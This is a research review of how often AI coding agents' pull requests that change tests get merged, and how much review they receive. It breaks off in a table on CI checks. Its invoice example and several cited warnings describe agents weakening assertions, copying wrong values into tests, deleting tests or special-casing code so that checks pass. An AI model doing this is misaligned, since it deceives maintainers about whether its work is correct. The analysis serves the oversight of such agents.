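# Merge rates and review outcomes for AI-authored pull requests that change tests

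## Pull requests by coding agents and the data about them

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project, which the project's maintainers can discuss, send back for revision, merge into the main code or close. Coding agents now write many pull requests on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs commands such as the project's tests, reads the output and continues until it treats the task as complete. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) counts 932,791 pull requests by five such agents up to 1 August 2025.

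Many of these pull requests also change the project's tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the project and checks the result, and maintainers rely on tests to detect when a new change breaks existing code. An agent that can edit tests can therefore alter the check on its own work. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often people merge pull requests in which an agent has made a test less strict or written code that does nothing more than satisfy the tests. Existing studies measure related steps, and most of them use one dataset whose make-up limits what can be concluded from their figures.

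### From opening to merge

Coding agents differ in how they receive tasks and whose account they post under. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a maintainer assigns GitHub Copilot an issue (a written bug report or feature request), and Copilot opens the pull request itself. Devin takes tasks through the chat program Slack or a web page. Both post under their own bot accounts. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and, in most cases, Cursor post under the account of the developer who started them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that this developer is often an owner, member or collaborator of the repository, where the project's code is stored.

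A pull request usually opens with a title, a description and one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits. GitHub shows the edits as a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. Copilot, however, opens a pull request with no edits, adds them and then asks for review. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that in 99% of the Copilot pull requests that later changed tests, the commits present at opening changed no files.

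New commits typically set off continuous integration (CI), in which servers build the software, run its tests and report a pass or fail on the pull request. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, used the CI status of each pull request's last commit as their measure. This suits their purpose, but a test that failed on an earlier commit and later passed, for whatever reason, counts as a pass.

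Reviewers can leave general comments, comment on a specific line, or submit a formal review with a verdict, such as approval or a request for changes. The agent or a human then adds more commits, and CI runs again. In Li and colleagues' example, a human reviewer comments on Copilot's patch, and Copilot responds with a follow-up commit and a reply. The merged version may therefore differ from the one the agent opened, and later commits can remove a bad test edit or introduce one.

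Anyone with write access to the repository may merge a pull request. A project can make GitHub require an approving review by a second person, or a green CI run, before a merge, but neither requirement is on by default. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes the traditional loop as requesting a review, waiting for the code owner (the person responsible for that part of the code) and merging. Many agent pull requests skip the review step. In AIDev's sample of popular repositories, 24.2% of agent pull requests received a formal review, and 39.7% received any review or comment from an account other than the author's, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites other work in which a compatible 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review.

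Since about 71% of the pull requests in that sample merged, at least two in three of the merged ones had no formal review on record. If the project had enforced a rule requiring approval, there would be a review on record, so in those cases it either had no such rule or let someone bypass it. Someone may still have read the changes, because a developer who runs Codex can read the diff on their own machine, post it under their own name and merge it a minute later, and GitHub doesn't record that they read it.

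### One failing test and four ways to edit

Suppose a billing program adds 7% tax to every invoice. One of its tests builds an invoice for goods worth 100 and checks the total:

```python
def test_invoice_total():
    invoice = Invoice(net=100)
    assert invoice.total() == 107
```

The last line is the test's *oracle*, the part that decides whether the test passes or fails. Oracles are usually assertions like this one. A test without an oracle runs code but never checks whether the output is correct, as Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) point out in *All Smoke, No Alarm*.

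A maintainer then asks an agent to add discount codes. The agent rewrites the function that computes totals but leaves out the step that adds the tax, so the total is 100 and the test fails.

The agent can put the tax step back. The test file stays as it was, and every invoice is right again.

It can also loosen the assertion to `assert invoice.total() is not None`, which only checks that the total is not null. A total of 100 now passes, and so would 0 or minus 40. A *weakened assertion* is one that someone has changed or removed, without a change in requirements to justify it, so that the test accepts wrong behaviour it used to reject. Banik and colleagues class checks that a value merely exists as weak oracles, because they confirm that the code ran but don't verify its output. Deleting the assertion or marking the whole test as skipped goes further. GitHub tells reviewers to demand an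 explicit justification whenever an agent's pull request removes, renames or skips tests, and warns that some agents do this to get CI to pass, but gives no count.

Or the agent can leave the test alone and add a line to the production code (the code customers run) that returns 107 when the net amount is 100. This is *special-cased code*, production code that returns the expected answer for the tested inputs without solving the general problem. For an invoice of 200, the code still returns 200 when it should return 214. CI passes, and the test file does not appear in the diff. GitHub warns reviewers about "code that compiles, passes every test, and is wrong", although its examples are ordinary mistakes such as a missing permission check.

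The fourth edit is legitimate. Suppose the tax rate rises from 7% to 8%. The old expected value is now wrong, and somebody has to change the line:

```diff
-    assert invoice.total() == 107
+    assert invoice.total() == 108
```

But suppose the rate stayed at 7%, the agent's rewrite introduced a bug that adds 1 to every total, and the agent copied the 108 from the failure message into the test. A reviewer who opens the test file sees the same two lines. This edit weakens the assertion because the test now accepts a wrong total that it used to reject, even though the new line is as strict in form as the old one. The rest of the diff may reveal this, since a real rate change should also appear in the program's settings. But if the agent had raised the rate without being asked, the complete diff would match the legitimate one line for line, and a reviewer could tell them apart only by checking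 the issue or the tax law.

In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) make the general point that adding a test is largely self-contained, while modifying or deleting one requires understanding what it checks and why it should change. Automatic classification has the same difficulty. Banik and colleagues sort assertions by their form and caution that finding an equality check does not establish that it checks the right property. Their method would put 107 and 108 in the same class.

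Context beyond the diff helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) built a tool to judge whether a pull request contains evidence that verifies its change. They argued that the diff alone cannot settle this, so the tool also reads the description, reviews, CI results, any linked issue and the repository's file tree. When two people labelled 25 pull requests as a reference, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.154, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters were answering a broader question than whether an assertion got weaker, so the figure does not directly measure agreement on that narrower question. It is still a good reason to look for rater agreement in any study that sorts test edits into proper and improper ones.

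### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe building it by searching GitHub for a distinctive mark of each agent. Each search started from the agent's release date, or from 1 January 2025 if they found no official date. The table lists these marks and each agent's share of the later sample of popular repositories, using Ehsani and colleagues' counts.

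| Agent | Mark that the search used | Search starts | Pull requests in AIDev-pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name begins with `codex/` | 16 May 2025 | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name begins with `copilot/`, and the login is Copilot's | 1 January 2025 | 4,970 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account is the author | 24 December 2024 | 4,827 |
| Cursor | Branch name begins with `cursor/` | 1 January 2025 | 1,541 |
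| Claude Code | Text contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 | 459 |

The first release of AIDev held 456,535 pull requests and ran to 22 June 2025. The second held 932,791 and ran to 1 August. The full set has only basic records such as title, state and dates. Comments, reviews, commits and file-by-file diffs are available only for AIDev-pop, the 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). A study of how agents change assertions needs the diffs, so it has to use this subset. In the first release, AIDev-pop covered only repositories with at least 500 stars and held 7,122 pull requests.

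The pull requests in the current AIDev-pop date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, so findings from them apply to the agents of that period. Codex had been out for about ten weeks when the period ended.

Codex also supplies about 65% of the subset, so an average over all five agents mostly reflects Codex. Including Codex can even reverse a comparison. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used a later release to compare pull requests with and without a co-author line in their commits. Those with the line merged 21.8 percentage points less often, but when Yu and colleagues excluded Codex, those with the line merged 23.7 points more often. Only 8.3% of the repositories in AIDev-pop received pull requests from two or more of the agents, so a difference between Devin and Copilot may reflect differences between the projects that use them.

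The search marks also miss some agent work. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) looked for traces of agents in commits and configuration files across more than 180 million repositories. They found that a census based on pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters that show up in commits. Some agents leave almost no mark in the history and work under the developer's own identity. The 459 Claude Code pull requests in AIDev-pop are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative sample, and any comparison group of "human" pull requests is likely to contain some agent work. AIDev's current subset has no comparable human group, so Dautovi and Wu had to assemble their own. They found no eligible human counterpart in the same repository for 2,194 of the 3,760 agent pull requests they sampled.

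### Data on the agents of 2026

Newer data exist, but none simply extends AIDev-pop into 2026. The release that Yu and colleagues downloaded on 30 August 2026 ends in October 2025. It yielded 71,677 pull requests, added Google's agent Jules and lowered Codex's share to 49.6%.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 317,878 pull requests up to 29 September 2026, collected from GitHub's own platform for running agents. It also includes the logs of the sessions behind them, including failed sessions. This would be the ideal record for the invoice example, since a log can show that the test failed, what the agent tried next, and whether it loosened the assertion before or after attempting a real repair. However, 98.8% of the recorded workflow runs belong to Copilot, and the dataset doesn't include commits, so a researcher would have to extract the edits from the logs.

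A third source, CodAGE, is drawn from a public archive of GitHub events and runs to 15 April 2026. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) starts with CodAGE's 4.56 million candidate pull requests and excludes those linked to an agent only by their branch name. AIDev's search used branch names alone to identify pull requests by Codex and Cursor. Milanese and colleagues collected 114,134 Java pull requests up to April 2026, but only merged ones, so their dataset has no information on what reviewers rejected.

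### How studies recognise test files

AIDev-pop contains 711,923 records, each describing a file changed in a commit. That is too many to read by hand, so researchers identify tests by path and name. Haque and colleagues count a file as a test if its path includes a folder or file named `test`, `tests`, `testing` or `cypress` (a tool for testing websites). They also accept names that contain `test` or `spec` as a separate word, such as `test_math.py` or `user.spec.ts` but not `contest`, and names that end in `Test` or `Spec`, such as `UserTest.java`. They then exclude documentation and data formats such as `.md`, `.json` and `.yaml`.

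Banik and colleagues require both a matching path and one of 30 source-code file endings, which left them with 103,976 of the 711,923 records. Their patterns miss some files that the rule of Haque and colleagues includes, such as a `test_math.py` outside any test folder.

Haque and colleagues manually checked a sample of pull requests that are labeled as testing work in AIDev but in which their rule found no test files. About a third changed only configuration or documentation, another third changed no files, and the remaining third contained test files that the rule missed.

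For a study of weakened tests, some of these choices matter more than the overall error rate. Haque and colleagues count a pull request as touching tests when it adds or modifies a test file, and leave out deletions and renames. Their count therefore includes a pull request that removes the invoice test from a file that stays in place, but not one that deletes the whole file and changes no other test. Expected values can also be stored outside the test file. If the 107 were in `invoices.json`, both rules would miss a change to 108. Rust programmers often write unit tests inside the production file, and rules based on file paths miss those too.

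No such rule can detect special-cased code, which is in production files by definition. A study that selects only pull requests that touch tests will miss one whose only change is to return 107 when the net amount is 100.

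## How often pull requests that touch tests are merged

Maintainers merge most agents' pull requests about as often when they touch tests as when they don't. In AIDev-pop, the two merge rates differ by four percentage points or less for Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Devin is the exception, with a merge rate of 44.1% for pull requests that change tests and 60.6% for those that don't. These figures come from Haque and colleagues and cover every kind of test change, from a new test file to a changed assertion. Nobody seems to have published a merge rate for edits to existing tests alone, which is where a weakened assertion would appear. For Codex, which supplies most of the data, the person who merges is nearly always the person who ran the agent.

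### How many pull requests touch tests

Haque and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests that touch tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Most of that rise comes from Codex. Devin opened all 412 of the sample's pull requests in January, while Codex opened 69% of those in July. The share of Devin's pull requests that touch tests went from 31% to 34%. The table below separates Codex from the other four agents. The middle row is calculated from the study's monthly counts and rounded percentages, so it could be off by a point.

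| Share that touches tests | May 2025 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31% | 39% | 58% |
| Other four agents together | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| All five | 32% | 38% | 52% |

It is unclear why Codex's share nearly doubled in two months. People may have started to give Codex different work, or OpenAI may have changed the product. AIDev's creators used a language model to label each pull request by type of task, and Haque and colleagues found that test changes depend heavily on that type. 55% of Codex's new features touch tests, compared with 36% of its bug fixes and 8% of its documentation changes. The study doesn't break the task types down by month, so it can't separate the two explanations.

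In their newer set of merged Java pull requests, Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported ones include tests more often than human-authored ones of the same size. The difference is about 9 in every 100 pull requests in a typical repository, and it is clearest for changes of a few dozen lines, which people often submit without tests.

Within the same repository, agent-supported pull requests more often add tests, while human-authored ones more often modify or delete them. This is mildly reassuring, since weakening an existing check requires modifying or deleting it. But the dataset includes only merged pull requests, so agents may also propose many modifications and deletions that maintainers reject.

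### Merge rates by agent

Haque and colleagues calculate the merge rate as the share of closed pull requests that were merged, which limits the sample to 31,284 of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev-pop. Pull requests that only delete test files count as having no test changes, so the "without" columns below include some of the most drastic test edits.

| Agent | Merge rate without test changes | Merge rate with test changes | Median lines changed, without / with | Median time open, without / with |
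|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70.6% | 72.1% | 183 / 1,736 | 1 hour / 4 hours |
| Codex | 86.2% | 85.2% | 39 / 133 | 2 minutes / under 1 minute |
| Copilot | 53.8% | 56.8% | 49 / 323 | 6 hours / 24 hours |
| Cursor | 75.6% | 71.6% | 139 / 852 | 34 minutes / 7 hours |
| Devin | 60.6% | 44.1% | 78 / 335 | 3 hours / 39 hours |

The study gives no margins of error. Devin opened roughly 1,500 pull requests that touched tests, so chance alone can hardly explain its 16.5-point gap. Claude Code's 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance, because the sample includes so few of its pull requests.

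Pull requests that touch tests are three to ten times as large as those that don't, and except for Codex's, they stay open much longer. Haque and colleagues interpret the longer time as a sign of more human intervention. It could equally mean that large changes wait longer before anyone looks at them, since time open includes nights, weekends and other periods when nobody is reviewing.

Half of Codex's closed pull requests that touch tests were open for less than a minute, with a median of 133 changed lines. That is too little time to review 133 lines, so anyone who read the code did so before the pull request was opened. The 85.2% merge rate means that people who run Codex usually merge the changes they decide to post, but it doesn't measure how often a second person would have accepted them.

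Devin's tests are also edited more often after they are first submitted. Haque and colleagues looked at pull requests where the agent's first submission included all the test files, and checked whether any of those files were edited later. This happened in 59% of Devin's pull requests, 45% of Copilot's and 4% of Codex's. They could not tell whether an agent or a person made the edits. The merged tests in Devin's and Copilot's pull requests therefore often differ slightly from the ones the agent first proposed, so a study of weakened assertions has to look at both the first and final versions.

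Haque and colleagues also examined a smaller set of 4,325 pull requests that each link to exactly one GitHub issue, which gives a better view of changes that somebody had asked for. Of these, 1,955 touch tests. Codex's merge rate in this set is 93.4% without test changes and 81.5% with them, a gap of about 12 points, compared with 1 point in the larger set. Its pull requests with tests also stay open much longer, for a median of 18 hours. Devin's merge rate is 61.2% without tests and 26.4% with them, and its pull requests with tests stay open for a median of eight days. Copilot's pull requests with tests merge more often than those without in the larger set, but slightly less often here, at 60.5% against 64.4%. Cursor's and Claude Code's merge more often with tests, but the dataset contains few pull requests from either.

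One possible explanation is that test changes give reviewers more to object to when a pull request stays open long enough for someone to examine it. However, pull requests that link to an issue may also come from stricter projects or involve harder tasks, and the study doesn't control for either. Haque and colleagues suggest that a closed issue is a stronger signal that a human accepted the change, and at least 93% of merged pull requests in every group had one. But GitHub can close a linked issue automatically when the pull request merges, so a closed issue adds little evidence beyond the merge itself.

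### New tests and edits to existing tests

A merge rate for all pull requests that touch tests combines those that add tests with those that change tests the project already relied on, including changes that weaken assertions.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, come closest to separating them. After excluding pull requests that changed only comments or documentation text, they sorted 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests from AIDev by whether they changed production code, test files or both. They report how many in each group merged, and the last column shows the rates calculated from those counts.

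| What the pull request changes | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test files only | 495 | 430 | 86.9% |
| Production code and test files | 2,176 | 1,346 | 61.9% |
| Production code only | 2,211 | 1,692 | 76.5% |

The denominators in this table probably include pull requests that were still open. The merge rate over all 4,882 is 71.0%, close to the 71.5% for all AIDev-pop pull requests. The AIDev-pop rate is about 77% if only closed pull requests are counted. The table's rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of Haque and colleagues.

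The 14.6-point gap between production code with test changes and production code alone is large, but it doesn't show that maintainers dislike tests. Dipongkor and colleagues don't split the merge counts by agent or by size, and pull requests with tests are generally much bigger. The 86.9% merge rate for test-only changes may also reflect which agents wrote them. According to Haque and colleagues, 9% of Codex's pull requests are testing work, against 1% to 3% for the other agents. Codex opens so many pull requests that it accounts for nearly nine in ten of the testing tasks in AIDev-pop, and its merge rate is about 86.9% for any kind of work.

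Many maintainers don't insist on tests. Half of the pull requests that changed production code had no test changes, and maintainers merged three-quarters of those. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the test suites for 1,664 merged Python pull requests, leaving out any tests the agent had changed. In 64.8% of them, the existing tests executed none of the lines the agent had added. If CI passes on such a change, it shows at best that the rest of the program still works.

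A pull request counts as adding tests if it introduces a test function with a new name. It counts as modifying tests if it changes some part of a test file without introducing a new test function there. Of the 2,671 pull requests that touched test files, 1,983 added tests, 1,500 modified them and 812 did both. So 688, about a quarter, changed test files without adding a test.

Of all the groups in these studies, those 688 pull requests are the most relevant to the question of weakened tests. The group includes any pull request in which an agent replaces `== 107` with `is not None` in the invoice test and adds no other test. It also includes the legitimate change from 107 to 108, repairs to helper functions and other routine upkeep, which probably make up most of the group. If an agent loosened the invoice assertion and also added an unrelated new test, the pull request would be among the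 812.

Dipongkor and colleagues give no merge rate for the 688 pull requests, and the published totals don't narrow it down. Of all the pull requests that touched test files, 895 did not merge. That is more than 688, so the rate for this group could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone could compute it by matching the study's published patches to the outcomes in AIDev, but a person would still need to read the edits to separate weakened assertions from maintenance.

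Some merged pull requests delete tests. Dipongkor and colleagues looked at merged Java pull requests in which the agent's test changes did not increase how much of the new code the tests executed. Excluding those where existing tests already executed all of the new code, agents had deleted 82 tests and added 31. Some of those deletions must have been appropriate, since removing a feature means removing its tests. Only 64 merged Java pull requests that changed both code and tests could be analysed this way, so the sample is small, and nobody checked whether the deletions were justified.

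### How the mix of agents distorts pooled rates

The difference between 61.9% and 76.5% could arise because one group has a larger share of Codex pull requests, even if touching tests had no effect on any agent's chances. Codex's pull requests merge far more often than Copilot's or Devin's, and the gap lasted beyond the period AIDev-pop covers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports that in popular Python repositories up to November 2025, 90% of Codex's closed pull requests were merged, compared with 38% of Devin's.

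An example shows the size of the problem by applying Haque and colleagues' real merge rates for Codex and Copilot to an invented mix of closed pull requests. In this example, 1,000 pull requests have no test changes, 800 by Codex and 200 by Copilot, and another 1,000 have test changes, 500 by each agent.

| | Codex | Copilot | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without test changes | 86.2% of 800 = 690 merged | 53.8% of 200 = 108 merged | 797 of 1,000, or 79.7% |
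| With test changes | 85.2% of 500 = 426 merged | 56.8% of 500 = 284 merged | 710 of 1,000, or 71.0% |
| Difference | -1.0 points | +3.0 points | -8.7 points |

Pull requests that change tests have a merge rate of 71.0%, compared with 79.7% for those that don't. This 8.7-point gap comes from the different mix of agents in the two groups. When they change tests, Codex's merge rate is only 1.0 point lower and Copilot's is 3.0 points higher. The pull requests that change tests are split evenly between the agents. With the same split, those without test changes would have a merge rate of 70.0%, which is 1.0 point lower than the rate for those with test changes.

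In the actual data, the mix of agents leans the other way. Based on Haque and colleagues' monthly figures, Codex opened about 71% of the pull requests that touch tests and 61% of the others. Weighting each agent's merge rates by these shares gives a merge rate of about 76% for both groups. With the same mix of agents in both groups, pull requests that touch tests would merge about two percentage points less often, mostly because of Devin. Pooling can therefore hide a real difference as well as create a false one.

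Separating the agents may still not be enough. For example, the link between merging and a co-author line in commits reverses when Codex is excluded. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this link agent by agent in AIDev-pop. Among Devin's pull requests, those with the line were merged 33.5 percentage points more often than those without it. Among Copilot's, the difference was 41.2 points in the same direction.

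The study next compared pull requests by the same agent in the same repository. For Devin, the advantage of pull requests with a co-author line shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6, which is indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, it stayed at 36.2 points. But most of the Copilot pull requests without a co-author line had a single commit, and many were drafts marked as work in progress. Among Copilot pull requests with several commits, the advantage fell to 4.8 points. Only 38 of these had no co-author line, so the study can't exclude a moderate effect in this group.

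Perhaps Devin's 16.5-point gap arises because the projects that get tests from it are the ones that reject more of its work. Yu and colleagues found a similar within-agent gap for co-author lines, which disappeared when they compared pull requests within repositories. Nobody seems to have checked the test gap in the same way, though there's no reason to expect the same numbers for test changes as for co-author lines.

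Merge rates vary widely with the project in at least one kind of task. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 agent pull requests that try to make a program faster, taken from a later release of AIDev that runs to October 2025. Of the closed ones, 57% were merged. Projects that had merged few of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these, while projects that had merged nearly all of their earlier ones accepted 84%. Agents changed tests in 37% of the pull requests, and maintainers accepted those no more often than the rest, regardless of the kind of test.

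This fits older work on human pull requests. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Tsay and colleagues examined 659,501 pull requests. In that study, an author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did.

### Regressions that include test changes

Regression is meant to account for several of these influences at once. The usual kind here is logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a merge change with one feature while the other features in the model stay the same, and gives the result as an odds ratio. If 60% of pull requests without test changes merge, for example, their odds of merging are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.51 for test changes would lower the odds to about 0.77 and the merge rate to about 43%.

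*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covers 675 security-related pull requests by agents. Those with test code had about half the odds of being merged (odds ratio 0.51, p = 0.006) and took longer to review. Rabbi and colleagues call the lower odds unexpected and suggest that the agents' tests may be noisy or may fail to convince reviewers.

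Differences between agents may also explain this result. The 24 factors considered don't include which agent wrote the pull request, yet 121 of Codex's 142 pull requests in the sample were merged, compared with only 110 of Copilot's 282. If Copilot's pull requests contained tests more often, tests could appear to lower the merge rate even if they had no effect. The model does include the submitter's and the project's past success, which should account for some of this difference, but it's hard to know how much. Security fixes may also be a special case, since reviewers have good reason to be strict with them.

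Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, analyzed the closed pull requests in AIDev-pop. Their variables include the agent, the number of lines and files changed, the number of commits, whether anyone reviewed the pull request and how soon, and whether someone rewrote its commit history during review. Their one test variable is a yes-or-no indicator called "tests-added", which they define as whether the pull request modified test files, so it covers both new tests and edits to old ones.

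With all of those variables in the model, touching tests has no statistically significant association with merging. Having received at least one review has the strongest association, and larger changes merge less often. This analysis has weaknesses, but it is the best evidence that touching tests has little effect by itself. It also suggests that the lower merge rates elsewhere are partly due to the size of the change and the agent that wrote it.

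Nachuma and Zibran adjust their margins of error for similarity among pull requests in the same repository, but they don't describe a comparison within repositories like the one in which Devin's co-author effect disappeared. They also control for whether and how soon a review took place, which removes part of the effect of test changes if those changes affect merging by attracting or delaying reviewers. They plot the odds ratios without listing the values, so a reader can't easily tell a precise estimate of no effect from an uncertain one.

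The bigger problem for the question of weakened tests is that one indicator covers all test changes. If reviewers welcome new tests but are suspicious of edits to old ones, the two effects could cancel out and the indicator would show no effect.

Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 pull requests, half of them merged, and assigned each a main reason for its outcome. In 32, a reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent responded with matching revisions, and 30 of these merged. More commits or tests did not get a pull request merged unless they addressed the reviewer's concerns. This seems plausible, but the sample is unusual because all 30 merged pull requests went through such an exchange, while most agent pull requests in AIDev-pop have no comment or review from another account.

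### Who does the merging

The largest of these regressions reports no coefficient for test files, but it helps explain what a merge means in this dataset. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) combined the 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 by people, for a total of 40,214. AIDev has little detail on the human ones, so they collected the missing records from GitHub. They described each pull request with 64 features in six families: the size of the change and its commits, the description, the submitter, the repository, linked issues, and the review discussion.

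Yoshioka and colleagues measured how much each family of features matters by removing it from the model and checking how much worse the model fitted. The six features of the submitter account for 76% of the explanatory power for agents' pull requests and 69% for people's. Most of this seems to come from one feature, which records whether the same account submitted and merged the pull request. When it did, the odds of a merge are 5,419 times as high for agents' pull requests and 219 times as high for people's.

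An odds ratio of 5,419 suggests that the feature, whether the submitter merged the pull request, largely restates the outcome. Yoshioka and colleagues count open pull requests as unmerged, and the feature is almost always "no" for these because nobody has merged them. The ratio therefore doesn't measure the benefit of merging one's own work. The underlying percentages are easier to interpret. Submitters merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones.

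The self-merged share must be higher still for some agents. Copilot and Devin post under bot accounts, so someone else makes each merge, as Qi and colleagues note. If so, all the self-merged pull requests come from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which together account for about 80% of the merged pull requests in AIDev-pop. The submitter would then have merged roughly 19 out of every 20 merged pull requests by these three agents. Some of those submitters surely read the code carefully, and colleagues may have commented first, but the decision to merge was not an independent check on the work.

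Yoshioka and colleagues' separate models for each agent are consistent with this. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a merged pull request above an unmerged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is 0.997 for Codex, whose pull request outcomes depend mainly on the submitter features. It is lower for Copilot (0.775) and Devin (0.810), where someone has to decide whether to merge a bot's change.

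The merge rates of Copilot and Devin therefore come closest to measuring acceptance by somebody else. Copilot's pull requests merge slightly more often when they touch tests, but among those linked to an issue, the ones that touch tests merge slightly less often. Devin's pull requests that touch tests merge less often in both cases. Even for these two agents, the person who merges the pull request may be the maintainer who gave the agent the task, and may have checked only that CI passed.

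## How much attention reviewers give to test files

A reviewer usually has to look at the test file to catch a weakened assertion. Most merged agent pull requests have no record of a second person looking at any file. In studies of ordinary code review, reviewers commented less on test files than on production files. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for agents' pull requests alone.

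### Merges with no recorded review

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, counted "silent" merges, in which nobody except the author left a comment or a review. They excluded comments by bots. They sampled merged pull requests opened in June and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars, using a later release of AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, which also includes pull requests by people. Silent merges made up 79.3% of the agents' merged pull requests in AIDev and 49.0% in MOSAIC-3M. Much of that difference probably comes from Codex, which wrote 77% of the AIDev sample but only 11% of the agents' pull requests in MOSAIC-3M.

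Soualhi and Suleiman mainly studied pull requests that change both application code and deployment files. Deployment files control how servers test, package and release the software, so maintainers have good reason to check them. The researchers paired each of these pull requests with one that changed application code but no deployment files. The two pull requests in a pair came from the same agent, changed a similar number of application files, and either both changed tests or neither did. The researchers paired human pull requests in the same way.

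| Merged pull requests | Silent, application code without deployment files | Silent, application code with deployment files | Formally reviewed, without / with deployment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% | 47.5% / 53.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% | 52.5% / 36.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% | 72.2% / 73.4% |

Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' mixed pull requests merged without any recorded human inspection, compared with 19.0% of people's. Half of these merges happened within about half an hour. Pull requests with deployment files received slightly more review in AIDev and less in MOSAIC-3M, where the sample is small and the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The gap between agents and people is therefore better established than any effect of deployment files.

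One explanation for the gap is that maintainers use agents to write their own changes and then merge them. To test this, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 pull requests of all kinds in MOSAIC-3M whose authors had no formal role in the repository. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the human pull requests and 63.6% of the agents', a difference of 19 percentage points. After adjustment for size, test changes and the repository's popularity, the odds of review (not the review rate) were 63.7% lower for agents.

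This may not fully rule out the explanation. Copilot and Devin post under bot accounts, which GitHub seldom lists as members of a project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that the author was an owner, member or collaborator for only 1% of the review comments on Copilot's pull requests and 7% on Devin's. If Soualhi and Suleiman relied on the same GitHub label, a change that a maintainer requested from Copilot would count as an outsider's contribution. The maintainer would have less reason to write a formal review of it than of a stranger's work.

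A silent merge of an outsider's pull request also differs from a developer merging their own. Outsiders can't merge, so someone with write access either merged it or set up a rule that let a bot do so. That person may have read every line without commenting.

Soualhi and Suleiman recorded whether each pull request touched tests but did not report a separate rate of silent merges for those that did. Their argument about deployment files also applies to tests. About 77% of the agents' mixed pull requests in AIDev changed the CI configuration. When a pull request changes the workflow that checks it, a passing result gives no independent assurance. The same is true when the invoice test passes after an agent has loosened its assertion.

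### How to interpret Codex's 36 seconds

Haque and colleagues report a median closing time of 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, for Codex's pull requests with test changes. Since they round to two decimals, the true median could be from 18 to 54 seconds.

A user may have first read the diff in Codex's own interface and asked for corrections there, and GitHub's timestamps wouldn't reflect that. The low rate of later edits to Codex's test files is just as ambiguous, because users may have corrected the tests beforehand or nobody may have examined them.

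Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that Codex's pull requests merge faster than other agents'. They suggest that Codex's changes may be easier to check, or that people give it simpler tasks. Either could explain a merge within an hour, but neither explains one within half a minute. Nobody seems to have published data on how long Codex's users spend on a diff before they open the pull request.

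*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in AIDev's sample of popular repositories merged within six minutes. This figure combines five agents, though Codex dominates the total. The share was 80% among pull requests with no review or comment, while those that drew either took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Bots may have made some of the quick merges, but the records don't distinguish them from people.

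A long wait before a pull request closes is also poor evidence that a reviewer read it, because Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. Of the rejected performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, Devin closed 37 this way, and 26 of those contain no text by a human. In one case, Devin posted its notice about 209.8 hours after opening the pull request, which closed one second later. The same rule may partly explain the eight-day median wait for Devin's issue-linked pull requests with test changes, since most of those closed without a merge.

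### Merging past failing or missing checks

A maintainer who doesn't read a change may still rely on CI to test it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) measured how often CI had passed when developers merged pull requests from Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor. They ranked developers by the share of the project's closed pull requests each had written or reviewed, and classed roughly the top fifth as core and the rest as peripheral. The analysis covers pull requests where the same developer gave the agent its task and merged the result.

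| | Peripheral developers | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 5,319 | 1,018 |
| Average number of checks run | 8.1 | 9.3 |
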